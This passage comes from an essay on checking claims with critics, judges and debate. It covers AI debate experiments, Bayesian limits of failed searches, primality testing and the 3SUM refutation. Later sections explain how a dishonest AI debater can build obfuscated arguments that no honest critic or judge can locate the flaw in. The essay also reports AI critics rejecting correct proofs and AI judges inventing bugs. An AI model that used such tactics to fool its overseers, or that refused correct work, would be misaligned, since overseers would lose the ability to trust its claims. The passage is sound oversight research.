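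In the gpt-oss pairing, a judge rejected an equally simple counterexample with a stated confidence of 0.99. The program had to count the points to block on a grid, and for n = 0 it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this case, although it wrongly gave the program's output as 0. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not have.

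Other objections were false. On a logic puzzle, one critic worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and it repeated the objection after the proposer had quoted the row. On a programming problem, another critic skipped a subtraction while tracing the code and got −1, but the program gives 3. Critics objected to correct answers in 3% to 11% of the programming cases and in under 2% of the logic cases. A judge also made up a bug and overruled a proposer and critic who had both correctly found the program sound.

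These judges worked from text alone. Anyone who can run the program should enter the disputed input and note the output before reading what either side wrote about it. A judge who cannot run it should copy the relevant line from the original program, rather than from the critic's quotation, and use it to work through the case.

### Objections in advanced mathematics

A judge can check one disputed step of a long proof, even though running a program cannot settle whether the proof is correct. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models this way. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question with an answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models could challenge the question and its answer, and only questions that survived were used. The other models then answered these questions, and the model that wrote each question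 critiqued their answers.

The critic could raise an objection of error, ill-posedness or obscurity. For error, the critic had to name a specific mistake, such as a false step or a lemma with a counterexample. Ill-posedness meant that the question was ambiguous or contradictory, and obscurity meant that the answer left out too much for anyone to check it with reasonable effort. After a debate of up to five turns a side, the six models not involved in the dispute voted. A unanimous ruling stood. Otherwise the objection went to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who could uphold it, reject it or leave it unresolved.

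If the judges upheld an objection that an answer was wrong or unclear, it counted against the answer. If they agreed that a question was ill-posed, the team dropped the question and neither side scored. The team also dropped unresolved disputes.

Critics accepted 1,201 of 1,819 answers and objected to 618. The panels upheld 566 objections unanimously, rejected 10 and passed 44 to humans. These add up to 620, not 618, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The final scores imply that the humans upheld 27 objections to answers and rejected 15, so about 96% of the critics' objections succeeded. The panels disagreed in only about 7% of cases, even though the team counted two judges as disagreeing if they gave different reasons for the same ruling.

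These critics had less incentive to bluff than the trained critics of the previous section because nobody was training them to win, and they reviewed their own objections up to five times before submitting them. The weaker models also made many mistakes for them to find. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct.

A weak model can get individual rulings wrong without much effect on the overall ranking. When the team let any one of the eight models replace the human adjudicators, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Yet in one dispute, GPT-3.5 explained that an objection was valid and then voted to reject it. The disputed answer had used the name "trace norm" for a different quantity, and its author admitted the mistake.

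GPT-5.4 also compared answers that had survived all objections, pairing those to the same question. It found 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This check would miss pairs in which both answers are wrong but agree.

Two of the rules show why the judge should decide the critic's reward separately from whether the claim stands. If an objection contained several points and at least one was a real error, the judges upheld it. If the answer was wrong but the critic had misidentified the mistake, they rejected the objection and the answer won. The second rule is a reasonable way to stop critics from guessing, which is also why DeepSeek used a meta-verifier to check its critic's reasons. But someone deciding whether to use the answer should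 not accept it after a judge has noticed that it is wrong.

### Disputes that nobody can check mechanically

For many claims, a judge has to weigh two plausible accounts with no program to run or proof to inspect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people in this position. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

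Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The debates helped people correct themselves, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because the team had arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false belief about the general topic. A judge who is right 58% of the time is still too unreliable to make a final ruling.

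Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the team pooled the choices of small groups and gave confident members more weight. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Individual choices were also more often correct when people were confident. Across two of the experiments, 61% of all choices after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though only about a quarter of choices were that confident.

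The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The accuracy of three other commercial models barely changed. The paper's title is a little misleading, because even after its drop Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than the human judges. The commercial models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain. In other runs, when the team instructed models to hold a false belief, as some of the humans did, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4.

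Panels of AI judges also tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Forcing such panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges were also assigned different personalities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models caused the improvement. When the judges are all copies of one model, it seems safer to collect separate votes than to ask for a consensus.

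### Who bears the cost of doubt

Marro and colleagues could drop unresolved disputes because they were ranking models and had plenty of other questions. Someone who must act on a claim can't do that. If the deadline arrives and the judge is still unsure, the decision should depend on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the judge's probability that the claim is false, L the loss from relying on a false claim, and D the loss from setting aside a true one. By the same break-even reasoning as for the critic's decision to object, the judge should set the claim aside when

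$$q > \frac{D}{D+L}$$

Suppose a hospital wants to stop routine muscle tests for patients covered by the statin claim. If missing the injuries would be 30 times as bad as continuing unnecessary tests, the hospital should keep testing whenever the chance that the claim is false exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3%. An objection to the claim can therefore justify continued testing even if it is probably wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for someone choosing between two similar pieces of software, the threshold is 50%.

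Whether to pay the critic is a separate question. The simplest rule is to give neither a reward nor a fine for an unresolved objection, but this can encourage both sides to be unclear. A critic can block a claim with a vague objection, without risking a fine, if even a small doubt is enough to block it, while a proposer gains by making the objection hard to assess if doubt leaves the claim standing. The judge can discourage this by ruling against whichever side could easily have supplied the missing evidence. The obscurity rule of Marro and colleagues penalizes a proposer in this way for leaving out steps the judge needs. The same principle counts against a critic who reports a case of rhabdomyolysis but will not name the hospital to the judge.

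In the programming debates, the judge's instructions put most of the burden on the critic. To rule a program incorrect, the judge needed a specific input and a trace showing that the program gave the wrong output for it. Where the problem was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading. That is fair to a proposer who could not have known which reading the problem's author intended, but it does not protect a user who needs the program to work under one particular reading. That user should ask for a ruling on that reading.

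Before applying the threshold, the judge can often narrow the dispute. If the sides disagree about whether the woman took her tablets, testing a stored blood sample for the drug may settle it without an argument about statins in general. If no such test is possible, the judge can ask several independent people to rule, and leave the objection unresolved if their vote is split or hesitant. Anyone who then relies on the claim should keep the objection on file and note the missing evidence, so that a later critic who finds the blood sample can reopen the case without starting a new search.

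## What an unsuccessful search is worth

When a critic uses up the budget without raising an objection that the judge upholds, the claim stands. How strongly we should then believe it depends mainly on the detection rate, the probability that a search finds a counterexample when the claim is false.

### The odds after a failed search

Suppose half of 1,000 claims are false and the judge never upholds an objection to a true one. A critic with a detection rate of 90% refutes 450 of the 500 false claims. That leaves 550 claims, of which 500, or 91%, are true. A critic with a detection rate of 9%, about the best that any model achieved on REFUTE without seeing a correct solution, refutes only 45. Then 955 claims survive and 52% of them are true, so surviving that search barely raises the probability that a claim is true above the initial 50%.

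The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the claim is false, and let d be the detection rate. The search can come up empty because the claim is true, which has probability 1 − q, or because the claim is false and the critic missed the counterexample, which has probability q(1 − d). Dividing the second by the first gives the odds that a surviving claim is false:

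$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times(1-d)$$

The fraction on the left is the odds before the search, so a failed search multiplies those odds by 1 − d. The odds fall by a factor of 10 if the detection rate is 90%, and by a factor of about 1.1 if it is 9%.

The starting odds still matter. If a proposer is wrong nine times out of ten, the odds that a claim is false start at 9 to 1, and a failed search with a 90% detection rate only lowers them to 0.9 to 1, so nearly half of that proposer's surviving claims are false. The hospital that wanted to stop routine muscle tests needed the odds that the statin claim was false to be at most 1 to 30. Starting from even odds, a single search would need a detection rate of about 97% to get there.

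If a claim is false, 25 independent searches that each have a 9% chance of refuting it will all fail with probability 0.91^25, which is slightly under 0.1. Their failure is therefore slightly stronger evidence for the claim than the failure of one search with a 90% chance. This doesn't hold if the searches aren't independent. For example, if the critic scores 9% because it can always refute one false claim in eleven and can never refute the others, a second search adds nothing to the first.

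False alarms also make an unsuccessful search weaker evidence for a claim. If the judge upholds objections to a fraction a of true claims and the detection rate is d, an unsuccessful search lowers the odds that the claim is false by a factor of (1 − a)/(1 − d). With a detection rate of 90% and false alarms on half of all true claims, that factor is 5, compared with 10 if there were no false alarms. When the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and an unsuccessful search is not evidence either way.

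### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases an account of evidence on the same quantity. Mayo (2004) holds that a test indicates that an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected the error if it were present, and did not. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo calls the second property severity, which is the detection rate when the test is a search for counterexamples.

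A test can look impressive even when its severity is almost zero. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes a model that two researchers at Duke University built to predict which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. A student had warned that the researchers dropped over half of the original samples, keeping those that the model fitted best. Without the samples it fitted poorly, the model would have passed whether or not it worked. When Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the test cases separate from those used to build the model, its predictions were no better than chance.

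Mayo would not accept the calculation in the previous section as a measure of evidence, because a claim can be probable but badly tested. Severity measures how well someone has probed the claim. Part of this dispute disappears in practice, because two judges who disagree about how likely a claim was at the start can still agree on the detection rate and apply it to their own odds. A judge who has to act on the claim also needs the odds.

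The harder disagreement is about selection. A proposer who privately runs a 90% search on each of 20 false claims has an 88% chance that at least one survives, and can publish only the survivors. For Mayo, this makes the published result much weaker evidence, because the procedure as a whole was likely to produce a success. A Bayesian can reply that the other 19 searches were about other claims, and that the odds on this claim fell by a factor of 10 as before. The reply is correct if the starting odds were right. But a judge who didn't know about the 19 refuted claims would probably have trusted the proposer too much at the start, so proposers should have to report every claim they tested.

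Mayo also objects to Bayes factor tests, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, when the two do not cover every possibility. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" but is consistent with "90% of swans are white", so the Bayes factor in favour of the second hypothesis is infinite, even though nobody has checked whether the share is 90%, 30% or something else. Someone estimating a detection rate can make a similar mistake by considering only one way in which the claim could be false. Suppose 100 programs are each falsely claimed never to crash, and 60 of them crash on an empty list while the other 40 crash on one list in a trillion. A critic that finds 99% of the first group's faults and 1% of the second's refutes about 60% of the claims, and nearly all of the 40 or so it misses have the rare fault. The critic should therefore report which faults it looked for, so that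 the next critic can look for others.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) expresses severity as a ratio, the probability of passing if the claim is true divided by the probability of passing if it is false. If there are no false alarms, the ratio is 1/(1 − d), the factor from Bayes' theorem. The paper calls its version "severity-like" because a single number doesn't show which error the test was meant to detect.

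### Making counterexamples common

A random search's chance of finding a counterexample depends on what fraction of the cases are counterexamples, and rewording a claim can change that fraction greatly. The claim "561 is prime" is false because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Worded as "no number from 2 to 560 divides 561", it has six counterexamples: 3, 11, 17, 33, 51 and 187. Five random tries would miss all six about 95% of the time.

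By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime, then dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves remainder 1 for every base a from 1 to n − 1. A base that leaves any other remainder proves that n is not prime. However, 561 is composite, and 320 of its 560 bases still leave remainder 1. These are the bases that share no factor with 561. Composite numbers for which all such bases leave remainder 1 are called Carmichael numbers. If five bases are chosen independently at random, the probability that none of them shows 561 to be composite is (320/560)^5, or about 6%.

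The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, also checks intermediate steps of the same calculation. The exponent 560 can be halved four times, to 280, 140, 70 and 35. With base 2, the exponents from 35 up to 560 give remainders 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1, each the square of the one before after division by 561. The Fermat test uses only the final 1. But 67² also leaves remainder 1, and if n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1. This is because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Here 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 but is too large to divide either factor, so it is not prime. Only 10 of the 560 bases fail to show this with the Miller–Rabin test.

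| Form of the claim that 561 is prime | Counterexamples | Chance that five random tries all miss |
|---|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 560 divides it | 6 of 559 | 95% |
| Every base passes the Fermat test | 240 of 560 | 6% |
| Every base passes the Miller–Rabin test | 550 of 560 | About 2 in a billion |

The Miller–Rabin test also comes with a guarantee. For every odd composite number, at least three quarters of the bases show that it is not prime, so the probability that ten random bases all fail to show this is below one in a million. The Fermat test has no such guarantee, because some Carmichael numbers have only very large prime factors and pass the test for almost every base.

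Even with the guarantee, the chance that a number is prime after passing the test depends on the starting odds. Only about 1 in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime. If someone picks such a number at random and it passes ten rounds, the guarantee implies that the chance it is not prime is at most about 1 in 3,000, rather than 1 in a million. The true chance is much lower, because most large numbers that are not prime have far fewer misleading bases than the guarantee allows.

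The bases must also be unpredictable. The number 3,215,031,751 is not prime, but it passes the Miller–Rabin test with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. A proposer who knew that the critic always tried those four could choose that number and be sure it would pass. If the critic picks bases at random after the proposer has named the number, the guarantee holds even if the proposer is trying to cheat. The same precaution applies to any critic with predictable habits.

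The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, gives formal proofs the kind of random check that Miller and Rabin gave primes. An ordinary proof can fail because of one bad line in 10,000, which somebody who reads ten random lines will almost certainly miss. The theorem provides a way to rewrite the proof, at a longer but manageable length, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker accepts every correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Early versions of the rewriting turned the proof into tables of values of polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so tables of a million of their values differ almost everywhere, and a few random reads are likely to expose even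 a small error in the original proof.

Nobody knows how to do this for a claim about patients or for an argument in ordinary prose. As a modest substitute, programmers add checks on intermediate values, so that a faulty program stops even when its final answer would have been right by luck.

### Two searches that misled people

Without such a guarantee, the length of a failed search is little evidence of its detection rate. In 1919 George Pólya considered the claim that, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Of the numbers from 1 to 12, seven have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 12) and five have an even number (1, 4, 6, 9 and 10). In *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*, Humphries (2011) notes that the numerical evidence for the claim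 went up to 1,500. The first counterexample is 906,150,257, which is about 600,000 times as large.

Theoretical work provided better grounds for doubting Pólya's conjecture than the search for counterexamples did. Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture would require the heights of the zeta function's zeros to satisfy an exact equation with whole-number coefficients, which seemed unlikely. So specialists were not very surprised when Brian Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958.

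Michael Mossinghoff and Timothy Trudgian have since applied this lesson to two variants of Pólya's claim. In the original, each number up to x adds 1 to a running total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number, and Pólya claimed that the total never rises above 0. The variants give larger numbers less weight. When each n has weight 1/n^(1/4), Mossinghoff and Trudgian calculated that the total stays negative from x = 11 to 10^12. When the weight is 1/√n, the total stays at or below 0 from x = 17 to 10^12. Neither search found a positive total, yet they conjecture that the first total eventually becomes positive and that the second never does. Ingham's argument applies only to the first.

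People wrongly believed the 3SUM hypothesis for longer. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to 0. The method taught in algorithms courses takes time proportional to n², and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could have an exponent below 2. A single algorithm with a smaller exponent would be a counterexample. Researchers looked for one for decades, but found only speedups by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

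Researchers seemed to have searched even more widely than that. They had used reductions, which convert a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, to show that a fast enough algorithm for any of many other problems would also refute the hypothesis. Each failure to find one looked like further support. One of these problems, All-Edges Sparse Triangle, is to find which connections in a network belong to a triangle, and many specialists came to regard it as reliably hard.

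In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm that takes time proportional to n^1.9992. It solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and reductions originally built as evidence of hardness extend the speed-up to 3SUM. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. The model instead found the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The method modifies a 1982 matrix multiplication algorithm by skipping the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, starting from other algebraic identities.

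Other algorithms soon followed. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, gave a solution about five pages long that needs no matrix multiplication. Its central routine closely follows one that other researchers had published in 2010 for a different purpose. They used the same approach to refute the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five or any larger odd number of terms, which the October paper had left open.

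There were several counterexamples, and some of the ideas behind them had been in print for years. The decades of failed searches were probably variations on a few approaches, rather than the many independent attempts they had seemed to be, and the people making them had read the same papers and mostly expected to fail. The reductions added to the overcounting, because people could count failures on dozens of problems separately when the same missing idea explained them all.

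The old evidence still supports a weaker claim, that no practical algorithm solves 3SUM in much less than n² time. The new algorithm has not yet refuted this, because n^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than n² for a list of a billion numbers, and the algorithm has enormous fixed overhead.

### Measuring the detection rate

An editor can estimate a critic's detection rate directly by planting errors and counting how many the critic finds. Suppose an editor plants 40 errors in a long technical report, and the critic finds 30 of them, along with 12 errors that were already there. The critic's detection rate is about 75%. If it is equally good at finding genuine errors, the report originally had about 12/0.75 = 16 errors, of which about four remain undetected.

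Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, which could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. A failed search would therefore divide the odds that an error exists by between about 2.5 and 7.

The larger worry is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The author and perhaps several reviewers have already missed a genuine error, while a planted one may be a changed sign that anybody would notice. If the critic detected 30% of genuine errors instead of 75%, the 12 it found would be out of 40, leaving 28 undiscovered. The best errors to plant are therefore genuine mistakes that competent people once missed, such as bugs from a program's history, provided the critic has not already seen the corrections. Li and colleagues' method of deleting conditions from theorems can supply more, once somebody has confirmed that the altered theorems are false.

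Two critics can provide an estimate without any planting. Suppose they search the same program separately. One finds 20 bugs and the other 15, and 10 bugs are on both lists. The first critic found 10 of the second critic's 15, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. Its 20 bugs should then be two thirds of the total:

$$\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30$$

Together the critics have found 25 different bugs, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

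The formula assumes that a bug found by one critic is no easier for the other to find than any other bug. Similar critics violate this assumption. Imagine that the program really has 60 bugs, of which 30 are easy and 30 involve a kind of timing fault that neither critic understands. Among the easy bugs the critics behave as before, finding 20 and 15 with 10 in common. The estimate is still 30, although 35 bugs remain instead of five. Nothing in the two lists reveals the mistake. (If the critics divide the work, so that one reads the first half of the program and the other the second, the error goes the other way. They share few bugs, and the estimate is too high.)

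If both critics find nothing wrong with a single claim, the judge can't estimate anything from the overlap between their findings, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The judge has to measure what share of errors the critics find in similar claims whose errors are known, or in a large body of work with many errors, and assume that they would find errors in this claim at the same rate.

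Copies of one AI model are about as similar as critics can be. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The critic normally keeps a history of its earlier exchanges, which the system erases every three rounds. If a critic with a history accepts a draft, a critic without one must also accept it before the system counts the proof as finished.

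The team entered ProofCouncil in FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions were not public. On the tenth problem, the critic that had seen earlier rounds accepted drafts at seven different points, and a fresh critic rejected every one. The human referees also found the final proof incomplete. A critic that has spent several rounds asking for repairs may end up judging only whether the author has answered its objections, rather than whether the proof is right. This is only one problem, but using a fresh critic is a small burden compared with relying on a wrong proof.

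Erasing the history does not remove blind spots that come from the model itself. On the eighth problem, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical assertion not proved in the cited papers. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. Its review partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It rated the gap as serious only after it was given a human solution, and after it was given the referees' reports, it described the central assertion as unproved. Searches by ten more fresh copies would probably have been worth much less than ten independent searches.

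The copies can also share a misreading of the problem. In a separate trial on open problems from mathematicians, the team received reviews of 21 outputs. No reviewer found a false proof among those that claimed to solve the problem, but two outputs had solved an easier problem than the one asked. A critic that misreads the question the same way as the author is unlikely to object. After one model has searched, a critic built on a different model, or a person from another field, may add more than another copy would, even with a lower individual detection rate.

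The system could also be too cautious. On the third problem, its critics rejected every draft, although the referees judged the submitted proof correct apart from minor revisions.

### Why critics stop searching

A measured detection rate applies only while the critic keeps trying, and a critic that works for rewards may have good reason to stop. If 1% of claims are false, a search finds a counterexample in half of those, and each counterexample earns 100, the average income from a search is

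$$0.01\times 0.5\times 100=0.5$$

If each search uses time or computing worth 1 to the critic, the critic loses 0.5 on average by searching and does better to stay silent without looking. The judge sees the same silence as after a thorough search. Once proposers notice that nobody is checking, they have less reason to be careful, and false claims become more common until they reach 2%, the rate at which searching breaks even.

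Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*, a paper about Ethereum. Many computers on that network were supposed to rerun each program and confirm its result. A computer earned a reward for adding the next block of transactions to the record, but it earned nothing for checking other people's blocks, and checking delayed its work on the next one. When programs took long to run, a selfish participant did better to accept the results unchecked, which an attacker could exploit.

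One remedy is to raise the reward and, in proportion, the fine for rejected objections. If 1% of claims are false and a search detects half of the false ones, the reward has to exceed 200 times the cost of a search. Paying a flat fee for each search doesn't solve the problem, because a critic can collect the fee without searching.

Planting errors makes false claims less rare. In 2017, Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed doing this in Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations from a blockchain. A "solver" runs a program for a fee, and "verifiers" may challenge the answer. At random times the solver must submit a wrong answer, called a forced error, and a verifier who catches it wins a large jackpot. The solver commits in advance to both a right and a wrong answer, and a random number chosen afterwards decides which one counts, so a verifier can tell whether the answer is right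 only by doing the computation.

In the example above, planting errors in 2% of the claims brings the share of false claims to almost 3% and the average income from a search to about 1.5, which covers the cost. The organiser pays about 1 per claim in rewards for errors it planted itself. The scheme also depends on secrecy, because a Truebit solver that learns a forced error is due could tell a friend, who would collect the jackpot without checking anything.

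People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if no money is at stake. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) argued that many such misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake, since the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder pictures, some of the effect remained even when volunteers could correct themselves.

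Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

This is a problem for anyone who measures a critic with planted errors, because a test full of errors will overstate how well the critic does in normal work. With the miss rates from the luggage experiment, a failed search would seem to divide the odds that a claim is false by about 14 but would really divide them by 3.3. The planted errors should therefore appear unannounced among ordinary claims, at the rate the critic will face in normal work. Airports do something like this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of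 real bags. It is less clear whether AI critics become careless in the same way, but a critic trained almost entirely on true claims might learn to accept everything, much as the SymCE critic learned from imitation to reject true theorems.

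## False claims whose counterexample nobody can locate

A critic can know that a claim is false and still be unable to show the judge where it fails. This happens when the argument is too long for the critic to check. Showing the failure is easier when the critic can read the whole argument.

### When the critic can check every step

Suppose an AI proposer has reviewed the research on caffeine and reports that it improves learning in college students. Its instructions were to find the relevant trials, leave out any with clear flaws and combine the results of the rest. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a debate for such cases in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. It has three moves:

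1. The proposer writes out everything it did, including each judgement it made on a person's behalf, such as "trial 17 has no clear flaw".
2. The critic reads all of this and names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If the step is wrong, the claim fails, and otherwise it stands.

The side that is right can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For an argument with T steps, that side's work grows at most as T log T, which is only slightly faster than T, and the number of questions the judge has to answer doesn't grow. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge have little work to do.

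People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so a second version lets the proposer state a probability, say 3/4, that a person would see one in a given trial. If the critic disputes this figure, the judge asks a number of people, and the proposer wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw. The correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. This version saves work only if small changes in people's answers cannot greatly change the conclusion.

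Both versions assume that the proposer can write, and the critic can read, a complete argument that a patient person could have checked. That excludes much of what AI models have learned. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, discusses a model that quickly answers a question using a rule of thumb from its training, when a justification that people could follow might be as long as the training data.

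The proposer could try to save work by writing only an outline and then justifying only the step that the critic disputes. Suppose an argument has 1,000 main steps and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify. The full version has a million steps, while the outline and one justification together have 2,000. But the critic has to choose the right step to dispute from the outline alone.

### An error that neither side can find

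Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that the critic often can't tell which of the debater's claims to attack. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a test such as Miller–Rabin quickly shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. The debater picks X so that the two claims look equally plausible. The critic knows that they can't both be true, but doesn't know which to attack.

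Taken literally, the example has a loophole. One of RSA-2048's two prime factors is smaller than its square root and the other is larger, so the critic can identify at least one false claim wherever X lies. The debater can close it by claiming only that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below its square root, which would be enough to make the number prime, and splitting that range at X. Exactly one of the two new claims is false, and the critic has no known way to tell which.

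If the critic attacks one half of the range, the debater splits it again. A critic that always chose correctly would find the factor, so choosing correctly is as hard as factoring the number. A critic that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing correctly 20 times in a row. In the earlier debate about the number of primes below 2^30, the critic could always pick a wrong half, but the theorem assumed it had unlimited computing power.

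Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem and give a general recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a statement A that sounds like something an honest person would say. It should be probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that A is true and that A implies the answer. If the answer is a false claim F, the two parts are

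$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

If A is false, the first part is false. If A is true, the second part, A ⇒ F, is false, because F is false. Exactly one part is therefore false, but a critic who thinks A is 50% likely cannot tell which. The debater can then defend A by picking another uncertain statement, B, and claiming both "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false too. The debater can split A ⇒ F in the same way. Each round doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and an honest critic would give each a 99.9% chance of being true.

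### Why an honest argument can look the same

Arguments of this kind appeared in the physics debates that the OpenAI team ran with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano published three examples, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, the dishonest debater built a tree of statements in which every statement depended on those below it. At the early branches nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to read every statement. The team believed it could build such arguments for all the physics questions it was studying.

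The evidence consists of worked examples, without success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that the team had not tested this systematically, so it is unclear how often a new expert would fail to find them.

The judge can't reject these arguments by how they look, because honest arguments can look the same. An expert often knows an answer for reasons that a layperson cannot use. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see immediately that the ball slows down, but must then build a long argument from elementary statements for a judge without that experience. Two honest arguments that the team laid out for comparison were also long, and one had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a statement was certain or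 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to rule correctly.

Spot checks don't help much either, because a judge who checks 20 of the 1,024 statements at random will find the false one only about 2% of the time.

In the RSA example, an honest critic can explain that mathematicians know how to check the proof behind a primality test, so their failure to find an error in it is informative, while a failure to find a factor is not. Barnes and Christiano accept this, and they don't expect that example to defeat debate in practice. In the physics debates, the corresponding reason might be that one way of setting up the problem "feels" messier than another, and an expert can't easily convey that feeling to the judge.

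They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can settle only questions in the class MA, instead of PSPACE or NEXP. For questions in MA, every "yes" has a short certificate that a quick randomised check can confirm. Doubly-efficient debate covers roughly the same questions, so little hope remained of exploring an enormous argument by reading a small part of it.

### Whom each ruling wrongs

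Suppose the critic tells the judge, "There is an error somewhere in these 1,024 statements, but I don't know where." If the judge presumes the claim is true, the ruling is unfair to a critic who knows the claim is false, and to everyone who relies on the claim.

A judge who presumes that the claim is false is unfair to an honest proposer who needs 1,024 statements to explain what they know. As with any unresolved objection, the judge can decide what to presume by comparing how much harm each mistake would do. But always presuming that such claims are true will encourage long arguments, and always presuming that they are false will encourage vague objections.

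The judge could instead demand an argument short enough for the critic to check completely, and apply doubly-efficient debate. A reader of the 2020 post suggested something similar, with both sides writing out their full arguments before the debate. Requiring a short argument protects the critic and is fair to a proposer who had one but chose a long one, but it is unfair to proposers who know the answer and have no short argument for it.

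*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores testing whether the proposer can solve problems of the kind its argument depends on. In the RSA example, the critic chooses two primes, so it knows the factors of their product. It then asks a copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy cannot answer, the critic may continue the debate on this planted problem, which it can win. If the copy answers, the critic has to return to the original argument. Planted errors instead test how well a critic searches.

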